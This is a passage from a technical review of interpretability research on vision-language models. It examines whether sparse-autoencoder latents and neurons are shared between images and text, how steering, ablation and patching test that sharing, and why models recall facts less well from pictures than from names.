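In the SAEs described so far, each latent has one decoder direction, so sharing a latent between images and text causes reconstruction error when the model's directions for them differ. Separate image and text decoders avoid this error. A lighthouse latent can add φ when it reconstructs an image and ψ when it reconstructs a text, and both reconstructions can be perfect whatever the angle between φ and ψ. With separate decoders, shared activation is therefore not evidence that the model uses a shared direction.

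*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi et al., 2026) uses this design in a new adapter between two frozen models, the vision encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna. It cites VL-SAE as earlier work on a unified set of image and text concepts in one sparse space. Like VISTA, SAVERA changes what the language model receives, so it can't show which latents images and text would share in an ordinary VLM.

One encoder with 16,384 latents processes the original image features, the text, and image features that a small network has adapted for the language model. Each input has its own decoder, and the decoded adapted features become the image tokens. The encoder uses soft gates instead of a fixed top k, with a training target of 64 active latents per token.

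Shen and colleagues align the adapted image features with text in two ways. One part of the loss makes a matched image and caption more similar overall than mismatched ones. The other works on individual latents and includes the terms

(λ_diag/q) Σₖ (1 − Cₖₖ)² + (λ_off/q²) Σₖ≠ⱼ Cₖⱼ²

where q is the number of latents sampled and Cₖⱼ is the correlation between latent k on images and latent j on text, over matched pairs. The first term pushes each latent to rise and fall with itself across the two modalities. The second discourages correlation between different latents. SAVERA computes these correlations from the scores before the gates, so they can include latents that are barely active.

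Without either kind of alignment, the average correlation between a latent's image and text activations was 0.15 on held-out pairs. A shared encoder was therefore not enough to give latents the same meaning in both modalities. Full alignment raised this correlation to 0.56 and lowered the correlation between different latents from 0.081 to 0.041. The right caption also ranked first for 24.2 percent of images, up from 13.2 percent. These figures show that the training generalises to new pairs, but they aren't evidence that Vicuna and DINOv2 had the same concepts to begin with, since the loss directly rewarded the correlations.

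Alignment also improved the model's output, which the correlations alone don't guarantee. The share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 17.9 to 13.7 percent. But the adapted features lost some visual detail. A classifier trained on them judged spatial relations correctly 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for the original image features, and object recognition fell from 66.6 to 59.8 percent. SAVERA therefore feeds the original features back in at a later stage.

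### Checks on the methods that reward overlap

Matching-pursuit and structured SAEs don't use matched pairs in their losses, so the objection about rewarded overlap applies to the other three:

| Method | Setting | New data | Comparison with wrong matches | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sparse SAE (Kaushik and colleagues) | Joint embeddings | 10,000 held-out pairs | Classification against other class names | One music search |
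| Aligned SAE (Dhimoïla and colleagues) | Joint embeddings | FashionIQ searches | Image-text retrieval | Removing single-modality latents, editing searches |
| SAVERA (Shen and colleagues) | New adapter in a generative model | Held-out pairs | Retrieval of the right caption | Removing parts of the adapter |

Retrieval and classification results are good evidence that the shared latents distinguish right matches from wrong ones. But none of the three main papers counts shared latents on shuffled pairs, which would need no new training, or retrains the SAE on shuffled captions.

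Applying a group penalty to the residual stream of an existing VLM would also require deciding which tokens to pair. A photograph with 576 image tokens and a twelve-word caption have no natural one-to-one match, and penalising every combination would push the word "lighthouse" toward the latents for sky. One could instead apply the penalty to each latent's maximum over the image and its maximum over the caption. A maximum over hundreds of image tokens picks up chance activations, so the shuffled control would matter even more than it does for CLIP. Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether the structure they found in joint embeddings exists in generative models.

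## Testing whether the model uses the shared features

A latent can be active on both a photograph of a lighthouse and the word "lighthouse" even if later layers use only one of them. In an earlier example, a latent had the direction (1, 0), while the model represented lighthouses along (0.8, 0.6) in images and (0.8, −0.6) in text, so the latent had the value 0.8 on both. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer helps the model write about lighthouses, and that it takes the dot product of its input with (0, −1) and applies ReLU. The neuron outputs 0.6 for the word and 0 for the image, because ReLU turns the image's −0.6 into 0.

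Attention can have the same effect. An image token at layer 25 may look just like the word "lighthouse", but the resemblance can't affect the answer if no later position attends to that token from that layer on.

To test for use, researchers have to change activations during a run and watch the output. They have three main ways of doing this.

Steering adds a vector v to an activation h, with a chosen strength α:

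h′ = h + αv

If adding a direction v taken from text to the image tokens makes the model describe a lighthouse that isn't in the picture, then later layers respond to the text direction at image positions. But a very large α can push activations far outside their normal range, and the model's behaviour there may be little evidence of what it does in an ordinary run.

Ablation removes something. For a latent with activation z and decoder direction d, the new activation is

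h′ = h − zd

If the model then stops mentioning the lighthouse, it needed that part of the activation. If nothing changes, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

Patching copies a value from one run into another. To patch a latent from a text run into an image run, one computes

h′ = h_img + (z_text − z_img)d

If the lighthouse latent has the value 2.3 on the word and 0 on an image patch of empty beach, patching adds 2.3d to the image patch's activation. This strength is realistic because the model itself produces that value when it processes the word. Copying the whole activation would be a less precise test, because it would also carry over the modality gap and everything else at the word's position.

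In all three cases, the source of the vector matters. Adding a vector computed from images to image tokens can show that the model uses a direction for images, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the same direction for text.

### Neurons that turn patches into words

An early test of this kind used neurons instead of latents. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied the model in which Merullo and colleagues had connected BEIT to a frozen GPT-J through a linear map. GPT-J therefore processed the images with weights learned only from text.

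For each photograph, the model completed the phrase "A picture of". The researchers took the first noun in the caption and gave every neuron in GPT-J's MLPs a score:

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's activation on an image patch, and y is the noun's score before the softmax. The result roughly estimates how much y would fall if the neuron were switched off. Applying the output vocabulary to each neuron's output weights then showed which words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

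The neurons' words matched the images fairly well. On CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches an image, they averaged 23.43, almost as high as GPT-J's captions (23.62). A random baseline scored 21.74. These figures cover only the neurons with readable words, about half of those with high scores.

When Schwettmann and colleagues switched off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons for each image, about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's 458,752 MLP neurons, the noun's probability fell by 80 percent on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers hardly changed it.

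The 80 percent is less striking than it looks, because the researchers had selected the neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun. A stricter control would be to switch off the neurons for "horse" and check that the model can still caption a boat. The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) partly addresses this by showing that, for ten ImageNet classes, the neurons selected for a class were more active on new images of that class than on images of the others. This makes it unlikely that the method simply finds neurons that respond to every picture, but the comparison measures the neurons' activations, not their effects on the caption.

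The experiment is good evidence that images can activate neurons whose output GPT-J learned from text. The ablation measured only the effect on captions, so a full test of shared use would also require switching off the horse neurons while GPT-J completes a written story about a horse.

Schwettmann and colleagues also conclude that the translation from images to words happens inside GPT-J, because the words nearest to the image tokens at the input fitted the pictures no better than random words did (19.17 against 19.22 on CLIPScore). This claim is weaker than the ablation result, which doesn't depend on it. They compared image tokens only with input vectors for words without context, and LatentLens later found meaning at the input of other models that such comparisons had missed.

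### Image vectors steer LLaVA-NeXT, word vectors don't

Rajaram and colleagues tested image and text directions in the same model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. The image-derived vectors were the differences between ImageNet classes that they had approximated with SAE latents. They added each vector to every image token in a picture of the subtracted class. GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answers for coherence and how far they moved toward the target class, and its ratings agreed well with human judgments.

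These vectors worked, especially in the earlier layers. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm toward pizza, the model described a picnic, so the scene stayed outdoors. When they steered a picture of two lions toward backpacks, the model described two people in lion costumes at a moderate steering strength and two people with backpacks at a higher one.

They then tried steering with two kinds of vector derived from text: the difference between the output-vocabulary vectors of the two class names, and the difference between the activations at the chosen layer when the language model processed each name. Neither steered better than random vectors.

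This is the best evidence against shared use in LLaVA-NeXT, but both text vectors have known weaknesses. The vector from the output vocabulary fits the last layer, while steering works best in the early ones. The vector from activations was based on class names without the context of a sentence, and at an early layer the model has done little processing of the words. If the Mid-Layer Leap also occurs in LLaVA-NeXT, adding a word vector from layer 16 at layer 4 would be a fairer test than taking the vector from the same layer where it is added.

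Rajaram and colleagues suggest another explanation, that textual features appear mostly in late layers, when the model has stopped using the image tokens. Their ablation results fit this. Setting the image tokens to zero in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence.

A coherence score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that calls the lighthouse a church in fluent English would still score well. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from an object's patches in layers 15 to 24 of LLaVA 1.5, accuracy fell, so some visual information seems to move later than layer 12, at least in that related model. Zeroing the tokens and then grading answers about the objects in the picture would show whether the same is true of LLaVA-NeXT.

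The SAEs also passed a limited steering test, in which as few as 20 latents approximated an image-derived vector well enough to steer about as well as the original. But an optimiser had chosen those latents to match a vector that already worked, so the result shows that the dictionary can represent that vector's direction but doesn't show that the model uses each latent separately. In a single, more direct example, the researchers activated a latent for water on all image tokens, and the model described a cannon on dry land as having a moat full of water.

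### Text vectors that change answers about images

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) got more positive results in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They studied PaliGemma2 (3 and 10 billion parameters) and Idefics3 (8 billion). They computed the steering vectors in the text-only language models these VLMs were built from, so any effect must come from directions that remained after the later training on images.

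Their simplest experiment used a plain yellow-orange image. They took the direction for "red" from a text-only SAE and added it to the image tokens at layer 20 of the larger PaliGemma2. As they increased the strength, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A random vector would be unlikely to produce this sequence, so the text direction seems to act on image tokens as expected here.

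The main experiments used vectors for broader ideas, such as counting and spatial relations. The researchers computed them in three ways:

- Mean shift takes the average activation on words that express the idea and subtracts the average on other words in the same sentences.
- The SAE method averages the decoder directions of latents whose descriptions fit the idea.
- The probe method trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of words and uses its direction.

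The researchers chose the best layer and strength for steering on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a visual benchmark, and tested on 150 others. Steering with mean shift raised the smaller PaliGemma2's accuracy on spatial relations from 76 to 83.3 percent. But this gain came from steering the question's tokens, so it is weak evidence about image tokens.

Steering only the image tokens changed accuracy by −0.7 to +4.7 points across all models, methods and tasks. Accuracy rose in 11 of 18 cases, stayed the same in five and fell in two. The average gain was about 1.3 points, or two questions out of 150.

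The largest gain came on CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple scenes, where Idefics3's score rose from 59.8 to 94 percent. The researchers had used 50 questions to choose whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of steering image tokens. They also compared their vectors with prompts, not with random vectors given the same search over layers and strengths. A counting vector may help the model treat the question as a counting task without representing anything in the picture. The vector for attributes, such as colours, also improved answers about spatial relations, which suggests that some of the benefit is general.

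### Moving image tokens into text regions

*Through the LENS* replaces single directions with regions of activation space. For each layer it tests, the method fits 8,192 regions, each with a centre μ and its own spread. A region counts as text-dominated if at least 80 percent of the activations in it come from text. Steering then moves an activation part of the way toward the centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

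In the experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B received a plain grey image and an instruction to describe it. A language model scored the output from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well it expressed the region's concept, and the two scores were combined with a harmonic mean. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving the image tokens toward text-dominated regions scored 1.244, and moving them toward image-dominated regions scored 1.307. Moving text tokens toward image-dominated regions scored 0.921.

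At layer 8, each of the 8,192 regions was at least 80 percent image or at least 80 percent text, so none counted as mixed. LLaVA could therefore use activations typical of text at image positions even though its own image tokens were almost entirely in other regions. Low overlap doesn't rule out later layers using one modality's activations in place of the other's.

The scores show steering at its best, since each region used the most effective of 15 strengths. The baselines were tuned in a similar way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. People who rated 80 of the outputs also preferred this method to the other interventions, although naming the concept in the prompt worked nearly as well (1.43 against 1.64).

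At α = 0.8, only a fifth of the original activation is left. This is close to patching in a whole text activation, and LLaVA may then process the image position much as it would a typed word. So the experiment tests whether later layers can use text activations at image positions, but not whether a real photograph of a lighthouse supplies the same signal. Testing that would require removing the text direction from the photograph's own activations and checking whether the description changes.

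### What could explain the conflict

| Study | Model | What came from text | Picture | Effect at image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Difference between two class names | ImageNet photographs | No better than random vectors |
| Gan and colleagues | PaliGemma2 3B and 10B, Idefics3 8B | Vectors for counting and spatial relations | CV-Bench images | −0.7 to +4.7 points |
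| *Through the LENS* | LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 8 | Centres of text-dominated regions | Plain grey image | 1.244 out of 2 |

The difference between the models is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. *Through the LENS* also tested an ordinary steering vector, computed from 72 sentences that mention a concept and 72 neutral ones. It scored only 0.094 at the same layer of LLaVA-1.5. That score is for concepts from image-dominated regions, so the comparison with 1.244 is inexact, but the gap is very large. Adding a text direction barely worked there, as Rajaram and colleagues also found.

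The modality gap could produce this pattern. Suppose ordinary image tokens are at (10, 0, 0), ordinary words at (0, 10, 0) and the word "lighthouse" at (0, 10, 3). A later neuron adds the second and third coordinates, subtracts 10 and applies ReLU. It gives 3 for "lighthouse" and 0 for ordinary words and image tokens. The steering vector for lighthouses, computed from text, is (0, 0, 3). Adding it to an image token gives (10, 0, 3), and the neuron's value is still 0. Moving the image token 80 percent of the way to "lighthouse" gives (2, 8, 2.4), and the neuron's value becomes 0.4.

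An easy experiment would be to first move the image tokens toward the average text activation, which represents no particular concept, and then add the steering vector. In the example, this gives (2, 8, 3), and the neuron's value is 1. If ordinary text vectors worked in LLaVA after this move, the modality gap would have been the obstacle. If they still failed, the directions would probably differ.

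The pictures differ too. A vector that turns hay into pizza has to outweigh all the evidence for hay in a photograph, while a grey image contains almost no competing evidence. Changing an orange patch to red is also a smaller step than replacing an object. Running all the methods on both grey images and photographs would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the modality gap.

Research on audio-language models offers a useful example for designing stricter tests. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same label in recordings and in written descriptions, such as an angry voice and "The speaker feels angry". To exclude neurons that are always active, they ranked each neuron by its average activation for one label minus its average for the others.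 In all nine cases they could test, recordings and descriptions shared more of the top-ranked neurons when their labels matched than when they didn't.

They then shifted these neurons by an amount computed only from text while the model processed other audio, and compared the effect with shifting five random sets of the same size. In the two models whose language model had been trained on audio, shifting the shared neurons had a significantly stronger effect than shifting the random sets for 35 of 48 labels. In one case, it made a model label every silent clip "happy", compared with 20 percent of clips without any shift and 45 percent with the best random set.

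Removing the neurons also had a selective effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotions began to fall after the researchers removed 1,618 neurons, while accuracy on the other three tasks did not fall until they had removed 71,812. The researchers found largely the same neurons when the descriptions used synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry".

The effects were weakest in the third model, where steering beat the random sets for only 7 of 24 labels. Three models aren't enough to tell why. The third model's language model is frozen, which might suggest that training on audio creates much of the sharing, but the third model also uses a different language model from the others and receives a written transcript of any speech.

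### Testing the SAE against random dictionaries

Steering and ablation test how the model responds to a direction. When the direction comes from an SAE, researchers also need to ask whether the latent reflects the model or only how the SAE divides up the model's activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The soft-frozen version let each decoder direction move only if its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A third version kept its encoder fixed. They trained all the SAEs on text activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

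The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the latents' activations, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a patching test. RAVEL copies latent values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

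The soft-frozen directions still have a lot of room to learn, so calling them random would be an exaggeration. A cosine of 0.8 lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on RAVEL, at 0.57 to 0.62, but those scores are still uncomfortably high for random directions. RAVEL also trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, so a group of latents can succeed together even when none of them represents the concept alone.

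Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the directions, but the other three each recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a rare concept such as a lighthouse.

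A description that fits a shared latent in both modalities and a successful edit are therefore not enough to show that the model uses it. Researchers should also train a soft-frozen and a fully frozen SAE on the same image and text tokens and count the multimodal latents in each by the same rule. If Rajaram and colleagues' raters found as many in a frozen dictionary as in a trained one, the count would be weak evidence about LLaVA-NeXT. Korznikov and colleagues tested only text models, so the result for images is uncertain.

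### Testing the SAE with new seeds

The random seed can also determine whether a latent looks shared. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents an SAE learns depend on the seed, across three language models and several types of SAE. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. Latents that were likely to reappear carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. Different SAEs often found the same small subspace but divided it into latents differently, so the unstable latents weren't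 just noise.

A two-dimensional example shows why this matters for sharing. Suppose the model's direction for lighthouses is at 0 degrees in images and at 60 degrees in text, and the SAE can activate only one latent per input. One seed might give latents at 30 and 120 degrees. Both inputs then activate the latent at 30 degrees, so it looks shared. Another seed might give latents at 0 and 90 degrees, in which case the image activates the first and the text activates the second. Lighthouses therefore have a shared latent in only one of the SAEs, even though the model is the same and both SAEs span the same plane.

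When the subspace reappears but the latent doesn't, testing the whole subspace makes more sense. One can remove the plane from both image and text activations and see whether the model stops mentioning lighthouses in both cases. The result wouldn't depend on how a particular SAE placed its latents.

### A minimum set of tests

None of the image experiments above covers everything that a claim of a shared feature needs. For a latent that supposedly stands for lighthouses in both images and text, the minimum would be:

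1. The latent is more active on matched images and texts than on mismatched ones, in separate runs. The pictures contain no writing, some of the texts avoid the word "lighthouse", and the mismatched pairs include near misses such as piers and church towers.
2. Patching the latent's value from a text run into image tokens makes the model describe a lighthouse, and patching from an image run into text has a corresponding effect. Random directions of the same length and latents for near misses do clearly worse, after the same search over layers and strengths. Answers about the rest of the input stay the same.
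3. Removing the latent makes the model less likely to recognise lighthouses in real photographs and also in descriptions. Removing equally active control latents does much less, and other tasks hardly suffer.
4. Most SAEs trained from other seeds contain a similar latent that passes the same tests, and SAEs with frozen random directions rarely do.

Steering at unusual strengths can help find candidates, but it can't replace the second and third tests, because it may create a signal that real inputs never contain. If a latent passes the first test but fails the next two, the evidence supports only shared activation. If it fails only the comparison between seeds, the concept may still be shared, but the claim should be about a subspace instead of that latent.

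## What overlap shows about retrieving pretrained content

A latent that passes all four tests stands for one concept in both photographs and text. But a model learns much more than concepts in pretraining. A photograph of Bell Rock Lighthouse, which stands on a reef off the east coast of Scotland, could cause a model to retrieve three kinds of content:

- a concept, such as lighthouses or danger at sea
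- a fact about this lighthouse, such as that Robert Stevenson built it
- a particular text from the training data, such as Robert Southey's ballad "The Inchcape Rock", which is about the same reef

For a concept, the patching and removal tests are enough, as long as the model had the concept before its training on images.

Testing whether the model retrieves a fact about the lighthouse from a photograph requires a question that doesn't name the lighthouse, such as "Who built this?" A correct answer is evidence of retrieval only if the photograph doesn't show the answer and the model couldn't have guessed it from the question. A wrong answer is evidence against retrieval only if the model can name the lighthouse from the photograph and can name the builder when given the lighthouse's name. Otherwise, the model may have failed to recognise the lighthouse or never learned who built it.

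### Evidence for a particular text

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a standard test for memorisation in language models. Researchers split a sequence from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, then give the model the prefix and check whether it continues with the suffix.

One can also calculate the probability that the model gives the suffix. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so even a small value can be strong evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes setting the threshold by calculating it on texts that were not in the training data.

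Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model stored the text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence that language models can complete some texts verbatim even when those exact texts weren't in their training data. The paper also takes 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, removes every verbatim copy from the pretraining data, and tests a model trained without those copies. Few researchers can afford to run this control on a large model.

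With an image, the photograph takes the place of the prefix. The useful quantity would be

log p(stanza | Bell Rock) − log p(stanza | another lighthouse)

where the prompt is the same for both photographs. A clearly positive value would show that the Bell Rock photograph in particular makes Southey's stanza more likely. The model would also have to produce the stanza without first writing the title, since the title alone might be enough to trigger it.

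Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on VLMs in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model to name people in pictures that also had a number printed on them. The number was irrelevant to the task, and the loss didn't cover it. After 100 rounds of training, the model's loss on the name was lower with a person's own number than with someone else's about 70 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. But attempts to make the model state the number almost never worked. A model can therefore keep a trace of a training example that it can't reproduce, so a model's failure to recite Southey wouldn't show that his ballad had no influence.

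Training-data attribution looks for such influence directly by estimating which training examples contributed to an output. Measuring an example's influence exactly requires retraining the model without it, which *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) calls infeasible for multimodal models because of the scale of their data. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* uses gradients instead. It divides a training example's estimated influence among SAE latents, and then among the words and image patches where each latent is active. This could link an answer about Bell Rock to a phrase in one training example and a patch in another. But the result is an estimate, and an example can influence an answer even if the model hasn't stored its wording. None of these studies shows a model retrieving a particular text from pretraining in response to a photograph.

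### From strong overlap to retrieval

The case for retrieval based on strong overlap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same latents are active for the photograph and for a text about its theme.
2. These latents represent concepts that the model formed in text pretraining.
3. Later layers use them in the same way for images as for text.
4. The photograph therefore makes the model retrieve content from text pretraining.

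The first premise is the easiest to check, but only if researchers read the latents before the model has named the object. Otherwise they may be comparing two representations of words, as in the clock experiment.

An SAE can't establish the second premise, because it describes a finished model and doesn't show when each concept formed. If the language model was frozen during multimodal training, its concepts must have formed earlier. If it was fine-tuned, one can apply the same SAE to the original language model and check whether the latent already responded to lighthouses. If the model was pretrained on images and text together, there is no earlier text-only model to check, so the photograph might retrieve pretrained content without retrieving anything the model learned from text.

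Wen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by teaching a model new content. They invented 100 people and generated 100 training pictures and 100 training descriptions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to name the people from descriptions alone or from pictures alone, then tested it on new examples of both. Models trained on descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions, but only about 35 percent from pictures. Models trained on pictures scored 100 percent on new pictures and 62 to 68 percent on descriptions.

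So content transfers only partly between text and images. The 35 percent is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the names suit each person's gender and one of eight demographic groups, which makes 16 combinations for 100 people. A model that had learned only which names go with which combination would have about six to choose from and be right about 16 percent of the time.

Larger versions of Gemma scored higher on both kinds of input, but the proportion that transferred hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people improved transfer, but adding captioned photographs from COCO did not.

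Wen and colleagues also tried to make the models forget the names by training them to give different ones. When they used descriptions to retrain a model that had learned a name from pictures, it mostly lost the name for descriptions and kept it for pictures. If the model retrieved the name in the same way from both inputs, retraining on one should have affected both about equally. The result is only suggestive, because retraining may have added a separate response to descriptions without changing what the model had already learned.

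Testing the third premise requires the interventions described earlier, and word vectors failed such a test in LLaVA-NeXT. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because they support only the retrieval of a concept. The model could activate a latent for Bell Rock and use it to write "a lighthouse on a reef" without retrieving who built it.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that this second step can fail. They taught a model to name people from descriptions and to give a favourite three-digit number for each name. It did both almost perfectly, but when asked for the number directly from a description, it was right only 11 percent of the time. The task used only text, so a gap between modalities can't explain the failure. Even within one modality, then, a model can have the right concept without retrieving the fact attached to it. A model trained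 in the same way with pictures instead of descriptions scored 65 percent.

### The neurons that a mathematics model and a VLM share

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most striking figure for strong overlap. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one of the models during reasoning tasks, 4,703 (74.5 percent) were active in both. Four other pairs of models shared 48.0 to 71.5 percent.

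A neuron here is a single row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. It counts as active if setting it to zero would change its layer's output by more than a fixed amount. A model's list includes only neurons that are active for every input in the test set. This rule favours neurons that are active whatever the input, and a measure of shared concepts has to exclude those neurons.

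The inputs were not matched either. The text model received arithmetic word problems, while the VLM received geometry problems containing both text and diagrams. Each input also included the model's own written solution. The VLM therefore processed a lot of mathematical text, which could explain much of the overlap even if the diagrams contributed nothing.

Both models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family and probably inherited many of the same neurons from a common language model. The overlap may therefore show mainly that later training left those neurons in place, which would be useful to know about fine-tuning but isn't evidence that images activate them.

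Cui and colleagues switched off the shared neurons in three VLMs, and every score fell to zero. Switching off equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers and matrices caused much smaller losses. They conclude that the shared neurons are both necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The result shows that the neurons are necessary, but it counts against their being specific. One of the scores was for POPE, a yes-or-no test where guessing would get about half the questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers. Most of the shared neurons are in the attention keys, which help determine what positions a token takes information from, and damage there could disrupt almost any task.

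Their best evidence that the two models work alike is an experiment in which they added part of the difference between the two models' weights to the VLM, only at the shared neurons. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 48.8 to 53.3. The VLM can evidently use some of what the mathematics model learned. But the experiment adds content to the VLM, so it doesn't show that the VLM retrieves content it already had when given a diagram. Repeating the neuron count with diagrams that have no accompanying text, and with texts about cooking, would show how much of the 74.5 percent is related to mathematics or images.

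### The same entity as a name and as a picture

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can retrieve facts from images by giving them the names and pictures of the same celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They first asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the entities it got right. They then asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and repeated them with the picture, replacing the name with "the subject of this image".

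All five models did worse with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 45.3 to 27.6 percent, while Qwen2-VL fell only from 47.6 to 43.3 percent. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, so they had recognised the person but had not gone on to name the relative.

In this experiment, a model can still guess some answers from the pictures. For example, it can infer a player's language from his national shirt without identifying him.

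*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) used stricter controls. It kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the picture, could answer given both the picture and the name, and could not answer when the picture was uninformative, such as random pixels. Across seven VLMs, the models answered correctly 84.7 percent of the time from the name and 42.05 percent of the time from the picture.

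The selection slightly favours names, because the model had already answered every question correctly when given the name, and the questions were not similarly filtered for pictures. But this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 points.

The gap was widest on a task that needed no stored facts. The models had to add a number to a handwritten digit or multiply the two. They scored 98.66 percent when the question stated the digit and 31.28 percent when they had to read it from the picture, although they had identified these digits correctly when asked. Part of the problem therefore seems to be doing two steps in one go, as with the favourite numbers.

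The gap hasn't disappeared in newer models. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored about 8 to 28 points lower on questions about pictures than on text-only questions, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. These drops include cases where the model didn't recognise the picture, so they are weaker evidence about recall. Knowing about a cultural concept from text was only weakly correlated with recognising it in a picture (0.16 to 0.37).

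Ashok and colleagues come closest to connecting recall with overlap. In a LLaVA model, they compared activations at the last input position between runs with only the picture and runs that also included the name. The activations were more similar when the model could recall the fact from the picture alone, and the difference between successes and failures grew through the layers. Some of this is almost automatic, because the model usually answers correctly when it has the name. When it also succeeds from the picture alone, both runs usually end in the same answer, so their last layers should look alike. Similarity at the image tokens in earlier layers would be a fairer predictor of recall.

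### Recognition after the layers that look up facts

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Too Late to Recall* that the order of the layers explains why a model might recognise Bell Rock but fail to recall who built it. Earlier research on language models found that MLPs in the early layers look up facts at the positions of an entity's name. If a picture's tokens don't represent the entity until the middle layers, those MLPs have already run and can't look up facts about it.

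Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs with their own language models on 1,000 questions each. They discarded pictures that the VLM couldn't identify. Models trained on images and text from the start have no separate language model, so the comparison there is with the same model given the name. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of them, first when the model had to answer directly and then when it could reason in writing:

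| VLM | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

With 1,000 questions, differences of two or three points could be noise. Fine-tuning may also have damaged some of the LLaVA models' factual knowledge, which would make them do worse than the original language model even when given the name. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues still found a large gap between names and pictures when they tested both on the same VLM.

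Venhoff and colleagues then estimated which layers mattered for correct answers by adding noise to the name or image tokens and using gradients to find where the noise affected the output. The language models relied on the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two places when given an image, but the LLaVA models used only the middle to late layers at the last position.

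This analysis included only questions that each model had answered correctly. The LLaVA models can therefore recall some facts without the early lookup that their language models rely on, so missing that step only makes recall less likely.

To test whether the LLaVA models lacked the early MLPs' contribution, the researchers took 100 questions per model that the VLM got wrong and its language model got right. They copied the language model's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the VLM, which corrected 35 percent of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers chose the position by estimating where the copied outputs would push the VLM toward the language model's answer, and they reported the best range of layers. The result does show that later layers in LLaVA can use a fact once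 it is present. Copying the outputs for a different entity, with the same search for a position, would show how much of the effect depends on using the right entity.

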